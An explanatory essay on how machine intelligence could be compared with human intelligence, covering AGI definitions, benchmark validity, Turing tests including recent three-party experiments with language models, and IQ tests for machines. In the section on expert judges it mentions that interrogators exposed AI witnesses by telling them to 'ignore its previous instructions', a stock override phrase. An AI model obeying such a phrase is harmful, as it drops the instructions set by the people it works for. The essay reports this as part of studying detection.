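# A standard test for comparing machine and human intelligence, and the forecasts of parity by 2030

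## What a standard test of machine intelligence would have to do

No test for comparing machine and human intelligence has won general acceptance, though researchers have been proposing them since 1950, when the mathematician Alan Turing suggested judging a computer by whether it could pass for a person in typed conversation. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI*, written in September 2026 by the AGI Society, states that "there is no generally accepted empirical test for AGI." AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly a machine that matches people across the full range of mental abilities, and the society runs a conference and a journal on it. Jensen Huang, who heads the chipmaker NVIDIA, had just said that AGI had arrived, and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, had said much the same when his company released its new model, GPT-6 Astra, but neither gave a definition, a test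 or a threshold.

The lack of a standard test is not new. In *Tests of Machine Intelligence*, the AI theorists Legg and Hutter (2007) complained that few researchers knew of any alternative to Turing's test and that the field had mostly ignored the alternatives. Nearly two years after ChatGPT's release, *Beyond Turing*, in Communications of the ACM, said computer scientists still had no consensus on how to measure intelligence, or on what exactly to measure.

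### The basic terms

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics word problems. A program scores on a problem only when its short answer exactly matches the correct one.

A *human baseline* is the measured performance of a stated group of people on the tasks given to the machine. For ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive environments, the baseline is the number of actions the median human player took on each level. *Parity* means that a machine's performance equals that of a stated human group on a stated measure. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median player on 96% of the levels, so it exceeded parity with that player on those levels by that measure.

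*Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers claim it measures. For instance, language models have passed the bar exam, but the exam may be a poor measure of legal competence. *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (2025) quotes the critics Narayanan and Kapoor: "It's not like a lawyer's job is to answer bar exam questions all day."

*Reliability* is the degree to which repeating a test gives the same result. A model that gets an everyday question right on one run and wrong on the next will score differently each time. Rojas (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that Google DeepMind had built a benchmark of 544 prompts around this fault. Testers usually attribute a person's unstable scores to the test, but a language model's may come from the model itself, and repeated runs alone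 do not always show which is the cause.

*AGI* means an AI system that matches people across most or all cognitive tasks, but definitions differ, and a claim about AGI means little unless the speaker says which one they are using. OpenAI's charter, quoted in Hanna and Bender's *The Myth of AGI* (2025), defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires an AI to match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (One Useful Thing) uses a narrower standard, an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual work on a computer, and says that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" met it. It adds that this definition leaves out most actual jobs.

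### Three demands in one phrase

People who ask for a "standard, accepted test" want one that measures intelligence, puts people and machines on the same scale, and is accepted as the standard even by those who disagree about the result. A proposal can do well on any one of these requirements and fail the other two.

Intelligence is hard to measure because nobody can observe it directly. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) contrasts benchmarks with rulers and scales, since a benchmark measures an abstract quality indirectly and has no definite metric to check it against. Testers therefore have to give evidence that their test measures intelligence. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) lists the usual criteria: the tasks should cover the whole ability, not only the part that is easy to score; the scores should correlate with some outside criterion; and they should correlate with scores on tests of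 related abilities but not unrelated ones.

Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 articles from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024 that introduced benchmarks for language models. Most of the articles (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% of all the articles offered any evidence of construct validity, so readers of the rest have to take validity on trust. *The Benchmark Trap* concludes from this review that many benchmarks are largely useless. That conclusion goes further than the counts support, because an article can omit the evidence and still describe a good test.

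The scores themselves would provide more direct evidence, and *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examines patterns of agreement among fifty-six benchmarks. It also cites earlier work in which model rankings on many safety benchmarks correlated strongly with the models' general capability. If so, some of those safety benchmarks may just be measuring general capability again.

A test can become standard before anyone has settled the definition of intelligence, if there is a later outcome to check it against. In *Universal Intelligence*, a longer companion to their survey, Legg and Hutter (2007) recount how Alfred Binet put together thirty short everyday tasks in 1905, compared each child's result with those of children of the same age, and found that the scores predicted school performance. The modern descendants of his test go through years of trials before wide use. Most psychologists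 accept that they measure something stable that predicts academic success, and the remaining argument is over whether to call it intelligence. It is much less clear what outcome to use for other kinds of test taker. Legg and Hutter noticed this problem with animals, since bacteria might count as the most intelligent life on earth if the criterion were survival or the number of offspring.

The IQ scale does not carry over to machines, because an IQ score only places a person relative to a group, whose mean is set at 100 by convention. Legg and Hutter saw two obstacles to scoring machines this way. Some machines may outperform others by many orders of magnitude, and the distribution keeps moving as the technology improves, so a score of 100 would mean something different every year. They wanted an absolute measure instead. In a review of benchmarks by Bean and colleagues, only 32.4% of the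 articles compared their results with a human baseline, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing scores. Without these, a small gap between machine and human scores may be noise.

A better test may not be enough for people to recognize when a machine has matched human intelligence. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, points out that a phrase like "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" leaves open which humans, which tasks, and what conditions of access and effort. He tested the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks against several families of definition. The claim held under definitions based on task performance, but not under those based on human psychological tests, the speed of acquiring skills, or graded levels of capability.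 He could not reach a verdict under the economic definition because he lacked evidence about the replacement of workers. He did all the scoring himself, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, and says that independent raters have yet to check it. The individual verdicts may well have changed since then. But he used the same evidence throughout and the answer changed with the definition, which is enough to explain why two informed people can disagree about whether the same model is AGI.

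Some critics, including Hanna and Bender, would not accept any test, however well made, because they regard AGI as a vague term whose definitions mostly serve the financial interests of those who claim to be building it.

### Legg and Hutter's twelve properties

Legg and Hutter's 2007 checklist for comparing proposed tests of machine intelligence is still the fullest. They took most of it from what psychologists expect of a human test and extended it to cover machines. The table lists each property with a case that falls short of it, mainly from their discussion.

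| Property | What it requires | A case that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | The test captures intelligence, and not a related quantity or only a part of it | In Turing's test a machine gains by faking typing errors and slow arithmetic |
| Informative | The result is a number or a set of numbers, preferably absolute | A bare pass or fail |
| Wide range | The scale runs from very low intelligence to superhuman | Passing for a toddler, one proposed goal, settles nothing about higher levels |
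| General | The test applies to anything from a fly to a learning algorithm | A written exam |
| Dynamic | The score reflects learning and adaptation over time | Standard IQ tests, made up of one-off problems |
| Unbiased | No culture or species has an advantage | A visual task for rats, which learn some relationships far better by smell |
| Fundamental | New technology and knowledge do not force revisions | Mental arithmetic, once a hallmark of intelligence and now trivial for a machine |
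| Formal | The specification is precise, ideally mathematical | "The ability to carry on abstract thinking", a psychologist's definition |
| Objective | No judge's opinion enters the score | A judge who took a human for a machine because she knew too much about Shakespeare |
| Fully defined | Nothing remains to be specified | A proposal that leaves researchers to invent the problems later |
| Universal | The test does not take humans as its model | The Wechsler scale, a standard IQ test for adults |
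| Practical | A tester can run it quickly and automatically | Legg and Hutter's own measure, which nobody can compute exactly |

Some of the entries overlap. For example, a test modelled on humans is hard to call unbiased between species. Legg and Hutter also conceded that some of their ratings were debatable. The larger difficulty is that meeting several of the properties makes others harder to meet.

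The clearest conflict is between universality and practicality. To avoid favouring humans, Legg and Hutter's measure averages an agent's performance over every environment that a computer could simulate, so an exact score can't be calculated. A usable version would have to sample a finite number of environments, and they expected the sampling to introduce flaws that the definition did not have. They still refused to define intelligence by convenient tests, based on an argument from the study of randomness. If mathematicians called a sequence random whenever it passed a particular set of checks, someone could construct a sequence with a regular pattern that passed them all. Similarly, if an intelligence test had a fixed list of problems, an engineer could build a machine just for those problems.

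A static test can underrate a person who learns fast but has had little schooling. In a dynamic test, the tester sets a problem, gives feedback, sets another and watches how the subject adapts. This takes more of the tester's time and leaves more room for the tester's bias, so dynamic tests tend to be less practical and less objective, at least for people. Legg and Hutter thought software could do the tester's job for machines, and interactive benchmarks such as ARC-AGI-3 suggest they were right. The conflict between these properties looks more like an engineering problem than a permanent one.

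Generality is harder to achieve. A tester cannot explain a task to a fly, or to a program without language, and so has to guide the subject with rewards. If the subject fails, it may have been unable to solve the problem, or it may never have worked out what the problem was. Some researchers also distrust generality as a goal. In a passage quoted in *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark*, Raji and colleagues call the framing of a benchmark as general purpose "ultimately dangerous and deceptive", because it misdirects the design of tasks and plays down the subjective choices in the data. They are criticizing finite sets of questions that are presented as universal. Their criticism does not apply to a formal measure over all environments, though it might apply to a practical sample of those environments.

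A single score also creates a conflict between being informative and being unbiased. Someone has to decide how much weight to give verbal skill relative to spatial reasoning, and cultures differ in which abilities they value. Legg and Hutter doubted that anyone could compare human scores across cultures in a truly objective way, and adding machines does not make the weights easier to choose.

The checklist covers the three demands unevenly. Most of it concerns whether a test measures intelligence. A common scale appears under "informative" and "general", but the checklist does not require testing any people, and Legg and Hutter admitted that they did not know how well a human would do on their measure. The checklist does not mention recognition by the other side of an argument.

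### The proposals and the date

Existing proposals fall into five families, each of which gives up some of these properties to keep others. In imitation tests, a judge converses with a machine and tries to tell it from a person. In psychometric proposals, a machine takes the tests that psychologists give to people. Mathematical measures score any agent on how well it achieves goals across a range of environments. Tests of learning, such as the ARC puzzles of the software engineer François Chollet, measure how efficiently a machine picks up tasks its training did not prepare it for. Employment tests assess whether a machine can do the jobs that people do for a living.

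The year 2030 often appears alongside these proposals because early forecasters, including the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, extrapolated the growth of computing power and found that it would match their estimates of the human brain's capacity in the 2020s or close to 2030.

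## Passing for a person in conversation

The imitation game in Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) is first played by three people. A man and a woman are in one room, and an interrogator in another knows them only as X and Y. The interrogator exchanges typed messages with them, so that their voices give nothing away, and at the end has to say which is the man and which is the woman. The man tries to cause a mistake, while the woman tries to help the interrogator, and Turing thought she would probably do best to tell the truth. A machine then takes the man's part, and Turing asks whether the interrogator will be wrong as often as before.

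This criterion compares two error rates and sets no passing score. Later in the paper, Turing gave the woman's part to a man. Most researchers have since used a simpler version, in which a person and a machine both claim to be human.

Turing proposed the game to replace the question "Can machines think?" He thought that defining "machine" and "think" by ordinary usage would mean settling the question with an opinion poll, which he called absurd. The game also separates intellectual abilities from physical ones, since the interrogator can't see, hear or touch the players but can ask them about almost anything. His sample questions include a chess problem, a request for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge (the player declines) and a sum. The player spends thirty seconds adding 34957 to 70764 and answers 105621, which is wrong by 100. Turing didn't comment on the error, but such a mistake would help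 a machine pass for a person.

### Two forecasts and a mistaken pass mark

Turing believed that in about fifty years, around 2000, programmers could make computers play the game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of correctly telling the machine from the person after five minutes of questioning. He expected these computers to have a storage capacity of about a billion binary digits, some 6,000 times that of the Manchester machine of his day. He also expected people to speak of machines thinking by the end of the century without expecting to be contradicted.

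Turing sounded more cautious on BBC radio in January 1952, in a discussion with the mathematician Max Newman, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson and the philosopher Richard Braithwaite. He said it would be "at least 100 years", so 2052 or later, before a machine stood any chance with no questions barred, as the philosopher Diane Proudfoot recounts in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*. The two forecasts are compatible, because fooling an average interrogator three times in ten within five minutes is much easier than surviving unrestricted questioning. In the same discussion (Turing and Braithwaite, *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?*, 1952), he replaced the lone interrogator with a jury of people who were not experts on machines, and the machine had to fool a "considerable proportion" of them to pass.

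If a judge has a 70% chance of being right, the machine has a 30% chance of fooling them, and 30% later became a popular pass mark. *Who are you?* (2026), a paper on machines that imitate particular individuals, points out that the figure comes from Turing's prediction, not his criterion for passing. The best-known result of this confusion came in 2014, when the organisers of a London contest announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed by fooling 33% of the judges. The program posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which excused its gaps in English and general knowledge. Turing allowed the machine "all sorts of tricks", so he would not have objected to the disguise, but Proudfoot denies in IEEE Spectrum that the program passed his test.

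### The case for open conversation

The test's main attraction is that people can use it without first agreeing on what intelligence is. "I don't really see that we need to agree on a definition at all," Turing said on the radio. People decide that their neighbours can think by dealing with them, without examining their brains, and he wanted computers to be judged by the same standard. If he is right, the test avoids the problem Aguilera Briones ran into, where the verdict on the same machine changed with the definition.

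Free questioning also makes the test hard to prepare for. A benchmark's questions or answers may appear in a model's training data, a problem researchers call contamination, but a conversation that takes place after training cannot. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, describe the format as flexible, interactive and adversarial, because an interrogator who notices a weakness can keep probing it.

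### What the Loebner Prize rewarded

The longest-running public version of the test was an annual contest that the American businessman Hugh Loebner began funding in 1991. It offered a grand prize for a program that judges could not tell from a person, and a smaller prize for the most humanlike entry of the year. The contest ran until 2019, and no one won the grand prize.

The smaller prize went to somebody every year, however poor the field, so entrants worked on beating one another. Early contests confined each program to a single topic. Joseph Weintraub, who won the first one, chose "whimsical conversation", which made it hard to tell an irrelevant reply from a joke, and half of the ten judges took his program for a person. Other entrants gave their programs large stocks of ready-made replies and had them change the subject, answer questions with questions, and imitate the rhythm and corrections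 of human typing. In *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (1994), the computer scientist Stuart Shieber criticised the contest for encouraging such tricks at the expense of research. His criticism applies more to a yearly prize for the best entry than to Turing's test, which none of these programs came close to passing. But the contest did show that people can prepare a program for open conversation by designing it to evade questions.

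### Jones and Bergen's three-party experiment

Many recent trials have used a two-party game, in which a player talks to one partner and decides whether it is human. *Who are you?* describes an online version in which more than 1.5 million players chatted with partners for two minutes. They identified their partner correctly in 68% of all games and 60% of games against a bot. A player in this format may call everyone human. Jones and Bergen used Turing's three-party format, where the interrogator can compare the machine directly with a person and knows that exactly one of them is a machine. In earlier three-party trials with older language models, interrogators identified the machine more than 90% of the time.

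The two cognitive scientists, who released their first results in 2025, recruited 126 undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each participant played eight games, four as the interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator had a split screen, with a person on one side and an AI system on the other, and up to five minutes to question both before choosing the one that seemed human. The researchers analysed 1,023 games, with a median length of eight messages.

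Each language model received one of two prompts. The basic prompt told the model it was about to take part in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that it was human, and supplied background such as recent news. The persona prompt also told the model to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. The table gives each system's win rate, the share of games in which the interrogator picked it as the human over the real person. The last column comes from a later experiment with longer games.

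| AI witness | Undergraduates, 5 minutes | Prolific workers, 5 minutes | Prolific workers, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | Not tested |
| GPT-5 with persona | Not tested | Not tested | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, basic prompt | 26% | 47% | Not tested |
| GPT-4.5, basic prompt | 28% | 42% | Not tested |
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 17% | 25% | Not tested |
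| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 17% |

With the persona prompt, GPT-4.5 won 73% of its five-minute games overall. In both groups, interrogators chose it over the real person significantly more often than the 50% expected from guessing.

ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, served as a check on the interrogators, since a system may do well because it imitates people expertly or because the interrogators are credulous. An earlier two-party study, *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), had used it for the same reason. ELIZA won 23% of its games overall, so most interrogators could recognise a weak imitation. It won 27% among Prolific workers, which also shows that a 30% pass mark would be a low standard.

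The claim that LLaMa-3.1-405B passed is weaker. Jones and Bergen required only that a system's win rate not be significantly below 50%, a condition any system would meet in a small enough study. LLaMa with the persona won 49 of its 108 games against undergraduates, which is consistent with a true win rate of about 36% to 55%. ELIZA's low score shows that the experiment could detect a large difference between machine and human, but it could have missed a small one.

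Switching from the basic prompt to the persona prompt doubled GPT-4.5's overall win rate, from 36% to 73%. The researchers argue that the machine still passed, because the prompt is part of the machine. Every program needs instructions of some kind, they say, and a language model without any would admit to being an AI. That is a fair reply to anyone who calls the prompt cheating, but the win rate is still a poor measure of intelligence. The model was the same under both prompts, and using slang is unlikely to have made it twice as intelligent. The persona was also the best of five prompts in an exploratory study, so preparation helped here as it had for the Loebner entrants.

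The interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They mentioned linguistic style most often when explaining their verdicts. One of their more accurate reasons for judging a witness human was that the witness did not know something. Jones and Bergen suggest that the test measures humanlikeness, or how well a witness fits the interrogator's idea of a person. This would explain how a machine can seem more human than the humans. It also means that the same model could pass one year and fail the next if people's expectations of machines changed.

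### Longer games and different judges

The five-minute games gave interrogators little time to question two strangers. In the later experiment, 205 Prolific participants played 396 games that lasted the full 15 minutes, with nearly three times as many messages per conversation. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so the researchers used GPT-5, which won 59% of its games. Because GPT-5 is a different model, its lower score is weak evidence about the effect of time. LLaMa allows a better comparison because it had the same persona in both experiments. Its win rate among Prolific workers fell from 65% to 56%, and ELIZA's fell from 27% to 17%. Either drop could be due to chance, but both are in the direction one would expect if extra time helps the interrogator.

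*Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports another pass, in a three-party trial run in Finland in May 2026. The 66 participants each played judge and respondent at the same time, and 83% of them already used language models. The trial was small, but it was run by a different team in a different country.

The lack of expert judges is a bigger gap in the evidence. Jones and Bergen leave trials with experts in AI or psychology to future work, along with games of an hour or more (which the bet between Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor calls for), payment for correct verdicts, and practice with feedback. I would not assume that experts would do much better, because neither knowledge of language models nor frequent use of chatbots consistently predicted accuracy. Still, the most accurate interrogators typed nonsense or told the witness to ignore its previous instructions,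 and an expert would know to try both. Expert performance would not matter under Turing's 1952 rules, which kept experts on machines off the jury.

Non-experts also differ in how well they judge. The undergraduates did better than the Prolific workers against every system that both groups faced, perhaps because they could ask their fellow students about campus slang and places to eat. A test whose result depends this much on the judge falls short of what Legg and Hutter meant by objective. Replacing the judges with software has not helped so far. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), which used spoken dialogues, human judges were right 73% of the time and nine AI models averaged 45%. Several of the models called most dialogues human, while another tended to call them machine. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 63%.

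### Whether passing is enough

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that would pass for a person without any intelligence of its own. Its programmers write down every sensible conversation of a given length, say an hour. Whenever the interrogator types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with exactly what the two have said so far and sends the next line. The machine would talk as sensibly as its programmers, but all the intelligence in its replies would come from them.

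Turing and Newman had addressed a version of this objection in their broadcast. IEEE Spectrum reports that they said such a search might take "thousands of millions of years". This does not affect Block's argument that intelligence cannot consist in behaviour alone, which requires only a machine that is possible in principle. But Turing refused to define thinking. If passing the test is only evidence of intelligence, a machine that nobody could ever build does little to weaken that evidence.

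Nor can today's language models be lookup tables of Block's kind. Suppose an interrogator had only a thousand sensible things to type at each turn. A 15-minute game in the later experiment had about eleven such turns, so the table would need around 10<sup>33</sup> entries, while LLaMa-3.1-405B has about 4 × 10<sup>11</sup> adjustable numbers. Whatever the model does, it has to produce replies to conversations that nobody stored. (It may of course still do so in a shallow way.)

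John Searle objected in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) that convincing conversation does not prove understanding. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room and following an English rulebook for matching Chinese symbols with other Chinese symbols. To people outside, the man's written answers look like a native speaker's, but he does not understand a word. Searle concluded that a computer running a program doesn't either. The usual reply is that the man is only part of a system, and the whole system might understand Chinese even though he does not. Searle answered that the man still would not understand Chinese if he memorised the rulebook and did everything in his head. His critics still disagree.

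I think Searle's objection matters less for comparing machines with people than its fame suggests. It applies equally to an IQ test, a set of puzzles or a day's work, since a machine could in principle do any of these by following rules. Anyone who defines intelligence as the ability to do things, as Legg and Hutter did, can accept Searle's whole argument and still use such tests. No test of behaviour will be enough for people who think intelligence requires understanding.

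### Whether passing is necessary

Turing himself raised the opposite objection, that a machine might think but lose the game because it thinks so differently from a person, and called it "a very strong one". A man pretending to be a computer would likewise give himself away at once by his slow and inaccurate arithmetic. Turing replied that if a machine does play the game well, "we need not be troubled by this objection". But this reply only covers machines that pass. A machine that fails may be stupid, or it may be intelligent but bad at imitating a person.

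In *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (1990), the cognitive scientist Robert French argued that the Turing test is a test for specifically human intelligence. He imagined an island where seagulls are the only flying things that anyone has ever seen. The islanders' philosophers decide that something can fly if they cannot tell it from a seagull on a radar screen, so helicopters, bats and all other flying things fail. In French's version of the Turing test, the interrogator could survey a sample of people beforehand on, for instance, how good "Flugblogs" would be as the name of a breakfast cereal, and then ask the same question in the test. The answers depend on thousands of associations that people pick up by living in the world with a human body, and French expected that no machine without such a life could reproduce them.

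French seems to have underestimated how much of this a machine can pick up from text. Language models with no bodily experience were judged human more often than the real people they competed against. But the interrogators were ordinary people making small talk, so French's stricter version, in which the interrogator compares answers with survey data, remains open. The experiment does support his view that the test measures resemblance to people, because the models had to hide some of their knowledge to win. A more knowledgeable model would have had to hide more.

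### Attempts at repair

In 2003 the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum proposed a version of the imitation test that replaced small talk with expert discussion. The human player is a leading scientist in some field, such as astrophysics or molecular biology. The judge is another leading scientist in the same field, who poses problems and asks for explanations as one would with a colleague. The machine passes if the judge does no better than chance at telling it from the scientist. This avoids the problem of naive judges, and using slang wouldn't help the machine. But the test covers a narrower range of subjects than Turing's, and the machine would still have to avoid seeming suspiciously fast or well-read. Mustafa Suleyman and Andrew Ng later went further, with their own revised Turing tests based on work instead of conversation.

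The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad extended the test beyond conversation with his Total Turing Test, which he developed from the late 1980s. He thought words were not enough, because a machine might use them fluently without connecting them to anything in the world. To pass his test, a robot must be indistinguishable from a person in what it does with objects and people as well as in what it says. *Evaluation of the Hierarchical Correspondence*, a review of comparisons between brains and artificial neural networks, mentions a related idea, the embodied Turing test, in which a machine has to match the physical skills of a living creature.

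Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026) tried a more modest extension in *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*. They tested 37 AI agents on six tasks, including conversation, image captioning, word association and colour estimation. They ran 72,191 Turing-like tests with 1,916 human judges and ten AI judges, and found that the gap between people and machines was narrowing.

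Harnad's version makes a pass more convincing, because there are far more ways to detect that a robot is a machine than that a chatbot is. But it makes French's problem worse, since a program that could prove new theorems but had no hands would fail, and many people with severe physical disabilities would fail the robotic half too.

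## Giving machines the tests psychologists give people

Several researchers have proposed that machines take the same intelligence tests as people, because these tests produce a numerical score and psychologists have spent more than a century refining them. In the imitation game, an interrogator can only judge how human a machine seems.

### Where an IQ score comes from

An IQ test consists of a set of questions and a database of earlier results, according to MIT Technology Review's *IQ test result advanced AI machine matches four year old child's score* (2015). The results come from a norm sample, a large group of people who represent the population and take the test before it goes into general use. The test's publisher works out the group's average number of right answers and its standard deviation, which measures how widely individual results spread around the average. A formula then sets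 the average at 100 and one standard deviation at 15 points:

IQ = 100 + 15 × (raw score − norm average) / norm standard deviation

Suppose the norm sample averaged 40 right answers with a standard deviation of 8. A woman who gets 48 right is one standard deviation above the average, so her IQ is 115. Human scores roughly follow a bell curve, which means she did better than about 84% of people. With an IQ of 130, she would have done better than about 98%. IQ shows how a person ranks among other people, so someone with an IQ of 120 isn't 20% more intelligent than someone with an IQ of 100.

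Each age group needs its own questions and norms, because a test for adults reveals little about four-year-olds. A machine has no age group, so the tester has to choose one. MIT Technology Review reported in a headline that an AI machine had matched a four-year-old's score, but that result doesn't show how the machine would rank among adults.

### Psychometric AI

Bringsjord and Schimanski (2003), in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, proposed that the whole field of AI should aim to build machines that do well on the tests psychologists give people. They called this psychometric AI, after psychometrics, the science of measuring mental abilities with tests. They first defined an agent as intelligent if and only if it excels at all established, validated tests of intelligence, then widened the list to include tests of creativity, mechanical ability and other talents.

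Intelligence tests made for people are attractive because psychologists have already done most of the work. The tests are reliable, they predict success at school, and their scoring rules leave little room for a judge to be fooled. Schools and clinics already act on the results, so people accept the tests more than any AI benchmark. The tests also divide the problem into parts, so a builder who can't yet make a machine that converses like an adult can still work on one subtest at a time.

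The idea goes back to Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI. *Psychometric artificial intelligence* (2011), the introduction to a journal's special issue on the subject, recounts Newell's 1973 complaint that psychologists studied many small mental tasks and never put the results together. One remedy he proposed was to build a single program that could take a standard intelligence test, such as the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale (WAIS) or the Stanford-Binet. The program would have to follow the instructions for each task as well as carry it out.

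Early systems could do only parts of these tests. In the 1960s, Thomas Evans's program ANALOGY solved geometric puzzles of the form "A is to B as C is to what?" In one WAIS subtest, people arrange coloured blocks to match a pattern. Bringsjord and Schimanski's robot, PERI, could work out the arrangement in under a second and then put the blocks together with a mechanical gripper.

How much such a feat proves depends on what the subtest measures. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the statistical factor behind this tendency *g*, or general intelligence. Some puzzle tests correlate strongly with *g*. In Raven's Progressive Matrices, for example, the test taker picks the missing piece of an abstract pattern, and the score is a good predictor of how the person would do on quite different tasks. The WAIS relies less on this kind of prediction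 because it tests many abilities directly. One part asks general-knowledge questions, such as why car tyres are made of rubber and not plastic.

Legg and Hutter worried that a computer could be just a collection of specialised algorithms for answering common IQ questions, which nobody suspects of a human or even an ape. Such a computer could earn a respectable IQ while being nearly useless at anything else. They had the same worry about any fixed list of problems, and thought that adding more tests, as Bringsjord and Schimanski wanted, would only bring back the question of what to test for.

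### A program with an average IQ of 96

Legg and Hutter had a real program in mind. *A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests* (Sanghi and Dowe, 2003) described about 960 lines of Perl code, an undergraduate project that took a quarter of a semester.

The program searched each question for keywords, such as "next" and "sequence", to identify its type. For a number sequence, it then tried a short list of rules. If the gaps were equal, as in 7, 10, 13, 16, it added the same amount again. It also checked for multiplication by a constant, for powers, and for sequences in which each number is the sum of the previous two. Another type of question asks for letters that finish one word and begin another. Given "wi" and "nt", the answer is "re", which makes "wire" and "rent". The program found the letters by trying every possibility in a list of 25,143 words.

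The program could not handle pictures, grids of numbers, directions, comparisons, codes or odd-one-out questions. When one of these offered a choice of *n* answers, Sanghi and Dowe gave the program 1/*n* of a mark, the average score for guessing. They also retyped most of the questions into a format it could read.

The program's average over twelve tests was 96.27, close to the human average of 100. It scored between 95 and 112.5 on the eight tests from the psychologist Hans Eysenck, and 108, 84, 60 and 59 on the other four. The overall average therefore depends heavily on the choice of tests, since two-thirds of them came from one author who favoured the kinds of puzzle the program could do. Its best and worst scores differed by more than 50 points, or over three standard deviations on the human scale. Sanghi and Dowe noted that it did badly on tests of general knowledge and language, which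 people often find easier than the mathematical ones.

They did not conclude that the program was intelligent. One explanation they offered was that administering an IQ test takes little intelligence, because the questioner reads from a list and ignores the earlier answers. A single follow-up question from an interrogator in Turing's game would have exposed the Perl program.

### Detterman's challenge

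In February 2011 IBM's computer Watson won the television quiz *Jeopardy!* In response, *A challenge to Watson* (Detterman, 2011) offered, on behalf of researchers who study human intelligence, to construct a unique set of tests for any computer whose makers were willing and give it an IQ score. At the first level, the programmers could supply data and add algorithms for organising it afterwards. At the second level, they had to supply all the algorithms before the data, and the information would have to organise itself, as Detterman believed it does in people. He thought only a computer that passed the second level could count as truly intelligent, and he doubted that anyone would accept the challenge soon.

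Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012), in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*, replied that somebody had already done this. The Perl program might qualify only for the first level, because its author knew the question types in advance. But it had passed previously unseen tests, and with a budget like Watson's it could probably have covered many more question types.

Detterman's team could have written questions that defeated it. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo thought this would turn the IQ test into a CAPTCHA, the kind of distorted-letter puzzle that websites use to block bots. Testers would pick questions because current machines fail them, and would have to replace them as machines improved. Questions chosen this way may separate people from machines well, but that doesn't show that they measure intelligence.

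Even so, they preferred IQ tests to chess, quiz shows or the Turing test as a guide for AI. They objected to using IQ tests outside the population the tests were built for.

### Why 108 did not mean 108

*Measurement invariance* means that equal scores reflect equal ability in different groups of test takers. For a single question, it requires that two test takers of equal ability have the same chance of answering correctly, whichever group they belong to. A vocabulary question that uses a word familiar only in one region violates this condition, because equally able people from elsewhere will miss it more often.

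The Perl program violates it far more severely. Suppose a person and the program both score 108 on a test. The person's score is evidence about many things the test did not include, such as whether she could follow directions to a station or learn a new card game. The program's score is no evidence that it could do either, and we know from its code that it could not, so the equal scores do not reflect the same ability.

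Dowe and Hernández-Orallo explained, without using the term, why psychologists' usual methods could not fix the problem. An IQ score requires a norm sample, and there is no natural population of machines to draw one from. They called the notion of an average machine "ridiculous". Testers also judge a question's difficulty by how many people get it wrong, but a programmer can write a machine that fails the easy questions and answers the hard ones.

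Testers also can't simply choose the questions that correlate most strongly with *g* in people. Arithmetic is easy for machines and has a fairly low correlation with *g*, which fits the hope that the best human tests will be the hardest to fake. But series completion correlates strongly with *g*, and a student's program could do that too. Hernández-Orallo had found that people's results on a series-completion test he designed correlated strongly with their IQ test results, yet the Perl program scored slightly better than people. He and Dowe were not even sure that a general factor exists for machines.

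They concluded that a test for an unknown machine must not rely on any assumptions about the test taker, and that the difficulty of each task must be worked out mathematically. This demanding standard would exclude most of the tests now used to compare language models with people.

### What a language model's IQ rests on

Testers calculate a language model's IQ score the same way as a person's, by counting the right answers and looking up the total in a table based on human test takers. A score of 120 therefore means that the model got as many answers right as a person at about the 91st percentile. The model may not share that person's other abilities.

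Some of the objections to the Perl program don't apply to language models, and Legg and Hutter's description of a bundle of IQ algorithms no longer fits them. Nobody has to retype the questions into a special code, and a model that takes an IQ test can also write an essay about it. Language models also come close to meeting Detterman's condition for the second level, because engineers choose the learning procedure first and the model's abilities then develop from the data.

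The harder problem is that the model may have already read the questions. Designers of non-verbal IQ tests try to exclude questions that reward knowledge over reasoning. Gizmag, a technology news site, gives the example of the sequence 2, 7, 1, 8, which continues with 2 because these are the first digits of the mathematical constant *e*. Anyone who recognises the digits can answer without reasoning. Practice tests and their answers are widely available online, so a model trained on much of the internet may be able to answer many ordinary IQ questions from memory too. A psychologist would not trust the score of a person who had memorised thousands of practice questions.

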